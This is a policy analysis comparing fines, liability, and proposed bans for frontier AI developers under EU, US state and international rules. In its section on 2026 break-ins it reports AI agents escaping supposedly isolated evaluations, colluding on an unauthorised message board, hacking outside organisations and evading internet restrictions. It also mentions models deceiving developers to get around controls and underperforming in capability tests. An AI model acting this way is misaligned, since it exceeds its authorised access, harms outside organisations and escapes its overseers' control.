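The EU's AI Act has two main sets of fines. Article 99 covers companies that sell or use AI systems. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include all frontier models.

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15m if that is more. The Commission must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Providers can face the same fine for withholding documents or refusing to let the Commission test a model. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The law firm CMS notes that the year's gap was meant to give providers time to adapt. For models on sale before the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

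Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of Article 99, which sets maximum fines by type of breach. A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to 7% of its turnover or €35m, whichever is higher. The limits are 3% or €15m for most other breaches, and 1% or €7.5m for misleading the authorities.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, unless the company tests it in real-world conditions. A developer can therefore do the 4% run in Europe without risking a fine under the Act, as long as it does not release the model. Internal use is less clear, because the Act also covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.

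### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500m, who must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

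The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators weakened the bill by cutting the maximum from $10m and narrowing some categories of reportable incident to those that actually do harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so promising less in the framework reduces the developer's risk of being fined. The developer may weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

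*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is now $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The earlier limits were $10m and $30m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must also file a disclosure statement if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for a developer that does not file, which comes to $365,000 a year.

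Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that predates the governor's signature, starts these audits in 2028. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the Indian factories did when their auditors under-reported pollution.

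The same bill forbids large developers from developing a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles prior approval, except that the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe.

| Law | In effect | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Not before release | Unclear | Yes |
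| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Covers the developer, but does not restrict the run | Risk summaries | Safety report |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement and safety information |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement and risk summaries | Disclosure statement and safety report |
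| US tort law | Already | If it causes harm | If it causes harm | If it causes harm |

### Comparing the fines with the gains

Suppose a developer has a turnover of $70bn. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a similar figure for OpenAI in September 2026, but that figure is unaudited and describes annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and contracts over a year. The table shows the largest gain that each fine would deter.

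| Breach | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred if punishment is certain | If the chance of punishment is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice in the EU | 7% of turnover | $4.9bn | $1.2bn |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | $2.1bn | $525m |
| Misleading an EU country's authorities | 1% of turnover | $700m | $175m |
| New York, later violations | $3m | $3m | $750,000 |
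| California, or a first violation in New York | $1m | $1m | $250,000 |

None of these fines would deter a developer with $10bn to gain, even if it were certain to be punished. After paying the maximum fine under Article 101, it would still be $7.9bn better off. The 3% limit exceeds $10bn only for companies with turnover above $333bn. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had audited revenue of about $400bn in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, it could fine Google about $12bn, which would deter a $10bn violation if the chance of punishment were above 83%.

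The maximum fine for OpenAI in 2026 would be lower than even $2.1bn, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's finance chief put annualised revenue for 2025 at just over $20bn, a figure that is also unaudited. Three per cent of $20bn is $600m, or less than 1% of $70bn. The limit is therefore lowest, relative to the possible gains, for the fastest-growing companies.

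But for most of these duties, the fine should be compared with the cost of complying rather than with the $10bn gain, because a developer can usually comply and still train its model. If complying would cost $200m in testing and delay, a possible fine of $2.1bn is enough to deter a violation when the chance of punishment is above about 10%. The EU's fines are probably large enough to make big companies write reports and run tests, but they would be much too small to enforce a rule that required a company to give up the training run.

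The American penalties are weak even for modest duties. A company with an annual turnover of $70bn takes in $1m every seven and a half minutes. If complying cost $200m, California would have to prove 200 violations, at $1m each, before the penalties matched that cost. A developer also has no financial reason to report an accident if it expects the bad publicity to cost more than $1m, unless it thinks the news will come out anyway. California's protections for whistleblowers may do more than the fine to get accidents reported, because they make accidents harder to hide.

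### Are the EU's prohibited practices really banned?

Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI practices such as manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them, scoring them on their social behaviour, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that new prohibitions will apply from 2 December 2026, including one on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

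By Cooter's test, these fines are sanctions rather than prices, because authorities can consider whether a company broke the law intentionally. They can also consider what the company gained and raise the fine accordingly, but only up to the limit.

For a large company, the prohibitions probably work as bans. A company with a turnover of $70bn that could earn $200m by monitoring employees' emotions risks a fine of up to $4.9bn, so a 5% chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter it.

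The limit is much less of a threat to a small company that sells little besides the forbidden product. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act caps the fine at the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €5m, the cap is 7% of that, or €350,000. If the forbidden product earns it €1m in profit, the start-up can pay the fine and keep €650,000. This should not work for long, because national authorities can order a company to take an illegal system off the market, but unless they do, the start-up can in effect pay to break the law.

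Public bodies may face even lower penalties. Each member state decides whether and to what extent to fine its own public bodies, and fines on EU institutions for prohibited practices are capped at €1.5m.

Some of the prohibitions are also only partial. In practice, the ban on police using live facial recognition in public places is a requirement for prior approval. Police may use it for certain serious purposes if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves each use. In an emergency, they may start first and request approval within 24 hours.

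The new rule on sexual images is close to a negligence standard for developers. A company that sells an image generator breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such images, or if users can easily and foreseeably produce them and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. A company with good safeguards does not break the rule, even if a determined user gets around them.

Article 5 also prohibits only selling these systems, putting them into service and using them in the EU, so companies may still build them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that are prohibited within the EU. The prohibition therefore protects only people in Europe. The same gap would be much more serious in a ban on dangerous training, because an accident could cross borders.

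### Lawsuits, withdrawal orders and reputation

American tort law has no general limit on compensation for harm, and it applies at every stage from training to release. In theory, it is therefore the only existing penalty that could deter the 4% run. But the developer in the example cannot pay in full, so it expects to lose only $4bn under strict liability. American courts have not decided whether frontier AI is dangerous enough for strict liability. If they apply negligence instead, and victims could prove carelessness half the time, the expected loss falls to $2bn, and the developer would still go ahead to earn $10bn.

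Lawsuits can cost far more than the state penalties. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of about 500,000 books. That is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a violation in California. The case concerned copyright, not safety, but it shows how a law can make many small harms expensive. American copyright law lets courts award damages within a fixed range for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much they lost from each copy.

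Injury cases are harder to win because victims must usually show that the product caused the harm. But a company can respond to a lawsuit long before a court decides it. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The lawsuit was not its only reason, since the case had also attracted much publicity.

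Losing access to a market could cost a developer more than any fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. If a fifth of the $70bn turnover came from Europe, withdrawing all of its models there would cost the company $14bn a year in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine. Withdrawing a single model would cost less, and customers might switch to an older one.

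A company that ignores the request faces another fine of up to 3% of its turnover, so in principle it could pay and continue. For AI systems that a company builds on its own model, however, the Commission can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. At a turnover of $70bn, that is $9.6m a day, or $3.5bn a year. Daily payments are better than a single fine at stopping a continuing violation because the company cannot pay once and keep the profits. But neither power helps if the accident happens during training or the first days of use.

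Reputation may matter more than all of these. If a company is worth $1tn, a 1% fall in its value costs investors $10bn, as much as the whole training run is worth in the example. It is hard to know when investors or customers would react that strongly. They care about risks to themselves but may not mind a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

### The break-ins of 2026

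Several incidents in 2026 tested these rules. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating how well they could hack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Developers' agents also entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

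The known victims were mainly the organisations whose systems the agents entered. They had to find out what had happened and repair the damage, which can be expensive but is far from catastrophic.

That matters under California's law, because most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. A break-in that costs a company a few million dollars to clean up would probably not qualify on those grounds.

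The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' unauthorised message board might count. The law exempts evaluations designed to produce such deception, but OpenAI's evaluation was testing hacking, so the exemption may not apply. If this was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. It could owe up to $1m for failing to report, and up to another $1m for each breach of its own safety framework.

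The other AI laws were even less useful. The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models, and the Act largely excludes testing before release. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect.

Hacking laws are a poor fit too. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A company whose agents escape from a test can say it didn't intend them to break in. The victims could sue for negligence instead, though American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. Even if they won, ordinary damages would cover only the cost of the break-in. Weil would add punitive damages for the larger danger it revealed.

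Australia's Privacy Act allows much larger penalties for serious privacy breaches. The maximum for a company is A$50m or three times what it gained from the breach, whichever is greater. If a court cannot work out the gain, it can use 30% of the company's Australian turnover for the period instead. A penalty of three times the gain deters a deliberate violation if the chance of punishment is above one in three. But a developer gains little from an accidental break-in beyond the money it saved on safeguards, so the A$50m limit would probably matter more. The Act might not apply unless the agents had reached personal information.

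By early October 2026, the only known official responses to the break-ins were investigations, and no fine or judgment against either company had been publicly reported. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but a senator cannot impose a penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack cannot have caused it. Court cases and investigations often take years, so it is too early to conclude that the companies will pay nothing.

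The companies changed more on their own than any of these laws required. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. If the pause cost OpenAI even 1% of two weeks' revenue, at a rate of $70bn a year, that would be about $27m, or 27 times California's maximum penalty for a violation.

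Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this restraint came from fear of lawsuits, of losing customers, of stricter laws or of the models themselves. Customers do not seem to have left. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40bn in mid-August and near $70bn in late September, though neither figure is reliable.

Voluntary restraint did not solve the problem either. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It later shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These were large concessions, but OpenAI made them voluntarily and can end them when it chooses.

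## Judging the proposed bans on frontier AI training

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bans that developers could not lift for themselves, and a research institute has drafted a treaty that would impose one worldwide.

### What the proposals would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with certain abilities that could lead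 to superintelligence.

A temporary pause would cover many more models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the government would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. That seems to rule out even retraining a released model to correct a dangerous flaw.

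The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and approval for each system before deploying it. The length of the pause therefore depends on hiring and rule-writing, not on whether anybody has learned more about the risk. A president could end it early with weak rules or extend it for years by leaving posts empty, depending on their view of the law. At an interest rate of 5%, each year of delay costs about $0.5bn on a safe run worth $10bn. Society gets nothing in return unless somebody uses the year to find out which runs are dangerous.

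People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be shut out of the industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as the state forcing a company to dissolve and never trade again. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the government could confiscate assets and intellectual property linked to a violation, and order a company to disconnect or disable a dangerous system.

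By December 2026 neither version had left committee. Unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends in early January, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the new Congress. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass when he introduced it. President Trump has ruled out even compulsory licences for new models. Sanders had already introduced a U.S. Senate bill in March 2026 that would work by physical prevention, stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

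In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill against superintelligence, but bills from MPs outside the government rarely become law unless ministers support them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the British and American bills as parts of one movement.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published the draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold and about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed. Inspectors would monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Members would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and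 keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen of these chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a developer that hid a cluster just below the limit would gain little. The draft also restricts research that could make powerful AI cheaper to build, because such research would gradually make the thresholds useless.

### Defining a forbidden run

Lawmakers can define a forbidden training run by the abilities of the resulting model or by the computing power the run uses. A model's abilities make it dangerous, but nobody can be sure of them until the model exists, so under a ban based on abilities, a developer can only guess whether a planned run is forbidden.

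A ban defined by abilities therefore works rather like strict liability for creating superintelligence. Suppose the state always catches violators, dissolution would cost a developer's owners $300bn, and a training run is worth $10bn to them. If they think the run has a 10% chance of producing a forbidden system, they expect to lose $30bn and cancel it. If they put the chance at 2%, they expect to lose $6bn and go ahead. As with liability, the penalty does not deter an overconfident developer. It also could not be enforced if the system disempowered humanity, because no court would be left to dissolve the company.

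A ban's scope also depends heavily on its wording. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains. A model that equals people at many kinds of office work might meet the first definition but not the second. "Human performance" could also mean the performance of an average person or of the best specialist, and AI could surpass the average person years before it surpasses the specialist.

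A limit on computing power is much clearer, because a developer can calculate in advance how many operations a run will take, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. At typical speeds and rental prices, 10^25 operations cost roughly $15m, so the pause would stop many runs that have no prospect of producing superintelligence. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this level by mid-2025, and none of them had caused a catastrophe.

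The same limit would miss efficient developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit, yet it competed with leading American models released earlier that year. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, the government would have to cut the limit to about 3.5 × 10^24 after one year and 1.25 × 10^24 after two to keep forbidding models with the same abilities.

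| Test in the US bill | When a developer knows that it applies | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | After training | The law acts too late |
| Ability that could lead to superintelligence | After testing the trained model | The ban covers useful systems already on the market |
| 10^25 operations | Before training | The pause stops harmless runs and misses efficient ones |

A crude limit can still be worth having. With no rule, the earlier even mix of 1% and 4% runs costs society $2.5bn per proposed run. If a computing limit stops 90% of the dangerous runs and 60% of the safe ones, society gains $0.5bn per proposed run, which is also better than banning every run. But if more efficient training lets 40% of the dangerous runs fall under the limit, society loses $1bn per proposed run, which is better than having no rule but worse than a total ban. A computing limit is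 therefore most useful in its first years, before training becomes much more efficient.

### Does the US bill ban today's AI?

The bill's middle test is meant to catch dangerous systems before they become superintelligent. It lists six "precursor" characteristics, and the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any one of them. In a November 2026 article in Reason, Del Schlangen argues that AI already in use has some of these traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

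Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' own statement that existing models can do both, made in a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

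The best reply is that the sponsors intend this. When Casar introduced the bill, he said it would "immediately halt" certain dangerous abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Waiting for superintelligence would be too late, so the law has to forbid some ability that appears earlier, and if METR is right, that ability has begun to appear. Schlangen also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but so does every law that acts before harm. Laws against private possession of nerve gas, for example, apply before anyone releases it.

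This reply defends the purpose of the test better than its wording. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might describe ordinary programming ability, because coding assistants help AI researchers, like other programmers, work faster. It would be hard to remove a model's ability to help with AI research while keeping it useful for other work, because both draw on the same general skills in programming and reasoning. If the bill does cover such systems, its supporters have to justify giving up products that people already use, as well as future ones. They could narrow the test by naming a measurable effect, such as doubling the speed of research in an independent trial, but developers would then have a strong reason to make their systems perform badly in it.

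Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But limiting them to intentional violations would let most offenders escape, since a developer could truthfully say that it wanted a better product, not a forbidden ability. The greater problem with covering recklessness is that it could discourage testing, as a negligence rule can. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer might avoid tests that would reveal such risks. The new department could prevent this by requiring tests and choosing who carries them out.

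### When developers race

So far, we have assumed that the training run is worth $10bn to the developer whatever its competitors do. In a race, it is worth more. Suppose that a developer without a new model would lose $40bn of its existing business if a rival trained one. Training is then worth $10bn if the rival holds back, but $50bn if the rival goes ahead, because the developer also avoids the loss.

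A $15bn fine that the state always collects would stop the developer if it expected its rival to obey. If it expected its rival to break the law, it would break the law too, because even after paying the fine it would be $35bn better off than if it had obeyed. The rival faces the same choice, so the same fine could stop both or neither. To be sure of stopping both, the fine has to exceed $50bn. For a developer with $100bn, fines alone therefore work only if the chance of detection is above 50%, compared with 10% without the race. Dissolution that costs owners $300bn deters only if the chance of it exceeds about 17%, compared with about 3% without the race.

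Strict liability also relies on the developer's gain equalling society's. Most of the $50bn, however, is business that the developer would keep from its rival, and society gains nothing when customers merely change suppliers. Suppose the rival carries out a 1% run, which strict liability allows and which has expected damages of only $5bn. That raises the value of the other developer's 4% run to $50bn, above its expected damages of $20bn, so that developer trains its model too. Society loses $10bn on the second run even if both developers judge their risks correctly and can pay in full. A ban that both obey prevents this, because neither has to fear the other's new model.

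This is the strongest economic argument for a ban on frontier training. In theory, the government could get the same result from a penalty by adding $40bn to the expected damages, but it would have to know how much business each developer stood to lose. The argument depends on developers trusting that the law binds their rivals. If enforcement were weak, each developer would fear that the others were training in secret, and the value of breaking the ban would go back up to $50bn.

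In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training the month before. But a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so even a sincere promise is hard to keep.

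### An evolutionary model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study when punishment can stop such a race. In their model, pairs of teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability r, a disaster wipes out its winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

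Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the chance of disaster is 50%, and the prize is worth 100 per round at normal speed. If we ignore the smaller costs and earnings along the way, a team expects to earn the following per round.

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe teams share the prize and earn 100 per round between them. An unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize in fewer rounds, which makes it worth 150 per round, but loses it half the time. A team earns more by being unsafe whatever its opponent does, so unsafe behaviour spreads, even though two unsafe teams earn only 75 between them.

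When the prize is large, this conflict arises if

1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s),

which here means a risk between 33% and 78%. At higher risks, safe teams take over without any help. At lower risks, unsafe behaviour spreads, and the teams as a group earn more from it because the extra speed is worth the occasional disaster.

Han and colleagues then let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers somewhat. A safe team might, for example, report a rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it. If the punishment is severe enough to halt both teams, an unsafe team earns nothing when it meets a punisher but still earns 37.5 when it meets another unsafe team. A punisher earns 50 when it meets another punisher and roughly nothing when it meets an unsafe team. Punishers therefore earn more on average when the two types are equally common, and safe behaviour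 wins across the whole range where there was a conflict. If the punishment is milder, the unsafe team keeps moving and may still win the prize.

Punishment can also go too far. Suppose the chance of disaster is only 10%, so that two unsafe teams earn 67.5 each and two safe teams earn 50 each. If punishers could stop an unsafe team without slowing down themselves, they would win the whole prize whenever they met one. Safe behaviour would take over even though it left each pair of teams 35 worse off per round. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They found that rewards, which help safe teams move faster, do not cause it. For frontier AI, however, rewards such as sharing research with careful developers would also bring the most powerful models sooner.

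A later extension, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and three colleagues, 2022), let teams choose whether to promise to be safe, and punished only those that broke the promise. This produced good outcomes at every level of risk considered, because teams could decline to promise when speed was worth more than caution. The result depends on the punishment, and the AI companies' promises to pause had no penalty for breaking them. Another extension, *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2022), found less conflict when a few teams influence many others, and suggested that regulators could concentrate on those few. This fits frontier AI fairly well, since smaller developers tend to follow a handful of leading companies.

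The model is a poor guide to how much risk justifies a ban, because disasters in the model hurt only the team that caused them. Under the formula, skipping precautions at a 4% risk is the better choice whenever it makes a team more than about 4% faster. In the training example, that risk means $20bn of expected harm to outsiders, which the model leaves out. Much of what counts as over-regulation in the model would therefore be sensible caution. As in the model, though, a mild penalty may fail to stop a race that a severe one would end.

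### If development moves abroad

A national ban does little good if the run takes place in another country. Suppose the developer of the 4% run could move it to a country with weaker safeguards, where the risk would be 6%. The expected harm would rise from $20bn to $30bn, and the harm from an accident on this scale might cross the border. The ban then reduces the expected harm only if the chance that the developer moves the run is below two-thirds.

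Moving a frontier training run abroad would be difficult because the developer would need a suitable data centre there and engineers willing to emigrate and risk prosecution if they returned. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so the United States could refuse to export them to countries that allow the training. The Sanders bill would make it American policy to use export controls in this way. Britain has less power over where training happens. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company could train its models in data centres elsewhere. A British ban would therefore have to cover people who direct a run from Britain as well as the computers that carry it out.

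Foreign developers don't need to move to avoid a national ban. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would slow frontier development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his view that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Casar answered that people must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei could be right even though his company would lose a great deal under a ban.

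His argument depends on developers being able to control what they build. If they can, it matters very much who builds it first, but if they can't, the winning country gains nothing and each further attempt adds to the danger. Two independent training runs, each with a 4% risk of an accident, have a 7.8% chance of at least one. An American run reduces the total risk only if it prevents the foreign run or makes it safer, and there is little historical reason to expect a rival to give up because it is behind. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

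The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, opposes the American bill for a different reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral, although he supports a new AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even one of several years. The distinction is sensible, because a country that pauses alone for a year gives its rivals only that year to catch up and can use the time to negotiate. If it instead bans superintelligence permanently and unilaterally, it makes its main concession before talks begin, though a later Congress could repeal the ban.

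### An international ban or international liability

A country that hosts a dangerous run gets most of the gain and suffers little of the harm. If it would bear 5% of the damage from an accident, the 4% run brings it $10bn and costs it $1bn on average. It therefore has reason to welcome developers that other countries have turned away. An international treaty could change this incentive by banning such runs or by making the host country pay for accidents abroad.

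For the 1% run, liability gives countries less reason than a ban to stay out of the treaty. Under a ban, a member gives up the whole $10bn from the run. Under full liability, it keeps $5bn after expected damages, so it would gain only another $5bn by leaving. For the 4% run, the incentive to stay out is the same under either treaty, because a member gives up the run and a country outside gains $10bn.

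But somebody has to make a sovereign state pay. Under a 1972 convention, countries are strictly liable for damage that their space objects do on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6m for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3m. After the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, the Soviet Union, which had not joined the international agreements on nuclear liability, paid other countries nothing. A government that thought it could refuse a $500bn bill would ignore it when deciding whether to allow a training run. Members could require each host country to deposit money or buy insurance first, but the sums would be as hard for a country to find as they are for a company.

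A ban avoids the problem of collecting $500bn after a disaster, but its members must detect cheating before one happens. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries also signed in 1972, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. MIRI's draft treaty avoids that mistake by making inspection of chips and data centres central. The treaty would be far more intrusive than any national AI law, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors examine some of their most valuable and secret technology.

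A ban can also penalize countries that don't join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, so a country could not profit by staying out and selling to members. A treaty on AI could similarly deny advanced chips to non-members, if the countries that design and make the chips joined. This would work best against smaller countries hoping to attract developers. China is already building its own chip industry, so a treaty without it would leave the main foreign competitor free to keep training frontier models. American developers would then have the same reason to race as before.

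## Combining a ban, prior approval and liability

Governments seldom rely on one instrument to regulate a dangerous activity. An airline needs a certificate before it may fly, faces fines for breaking maintenance rules, and owes damages if a plane crashes. Liability fails when a developer cannot pay or misjudges the risk, prior approval fails when the regulator's tests are poor, and a ban stops safe training runs as well as dangerous ones. Combining them helps if one works where another fails, but it can raise costs without improving safety.

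### Shavell's four considerations

Some of the considerations that Shavell listed in 1984 favour liability for frontier training, and others favour regulation. Developers usually know more than officials about the risks and benefits of their models, which favours liability because liability lets them act on that knowledge. But a regulator may know more when the evidence needed to judge the danger is spread across companies that do not share it, or would come from research that no single company would pay for.

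The case for stepping in before harm occurs is stronger because the developer has a limited ability to pay damages and may never be sued. Those who cause harm tend to escape lawsuits when the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Liability is therefore weaker against misuse than against accidents, since a catastrophic accident would be difficult to hide, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which company's model wrote the code.

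Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to examine every training run. But lawsuits are expensive. RAND estimated that claimants received only about 42% of the $70bn spent on asbestos litigation by 2002, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could examine all of them for a small fraction of what is at stake.

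Shavell thought that societies' choices between liability and regulation are broadly rational. This is more plausible for industries with long accident records than for frontier AI, which has existed for only a few years.

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone when the regulator knows too little about each firm's risk and firms may escape suit or be unable to pay damages.

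A made-up example shows why. Suppose that without precautions, half of all factories would each do $4m of expected harm and the other half $196m each. Spending x million dollars on precautions divides a factory's expected harm by 1 + x. The safer factories should each spend $1m and the more dangerous ones $13m. A regulator that cannot tell them apart does best by requiring every factory to spend $9m. Under liability, if victims win compensation only a quarter of the time, the safer factories spend nothing and the more dangerous ones spend $6m each.

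| Rule | Safer factories spend | Dangerous factories spend | Average cost of precautions and remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1m | $13m | $15m |
| Regulation alone | $9m | $9m | $19m |
| Liability alone | Nothing | $6m | $19m |
| Liability with a $1m minimum | $1m | $6m | $18.5m |

The legal minimum is much lower when liability is also in force, because the dangerous factories exceed it anyway and the regulator can set it to suit the safer ones. But this works only if a factory that meets the minimum can still be sued. If compliance were a complete defence, the dangerous factories would cut their spending to $1m, and the average cost would rise to $51m.

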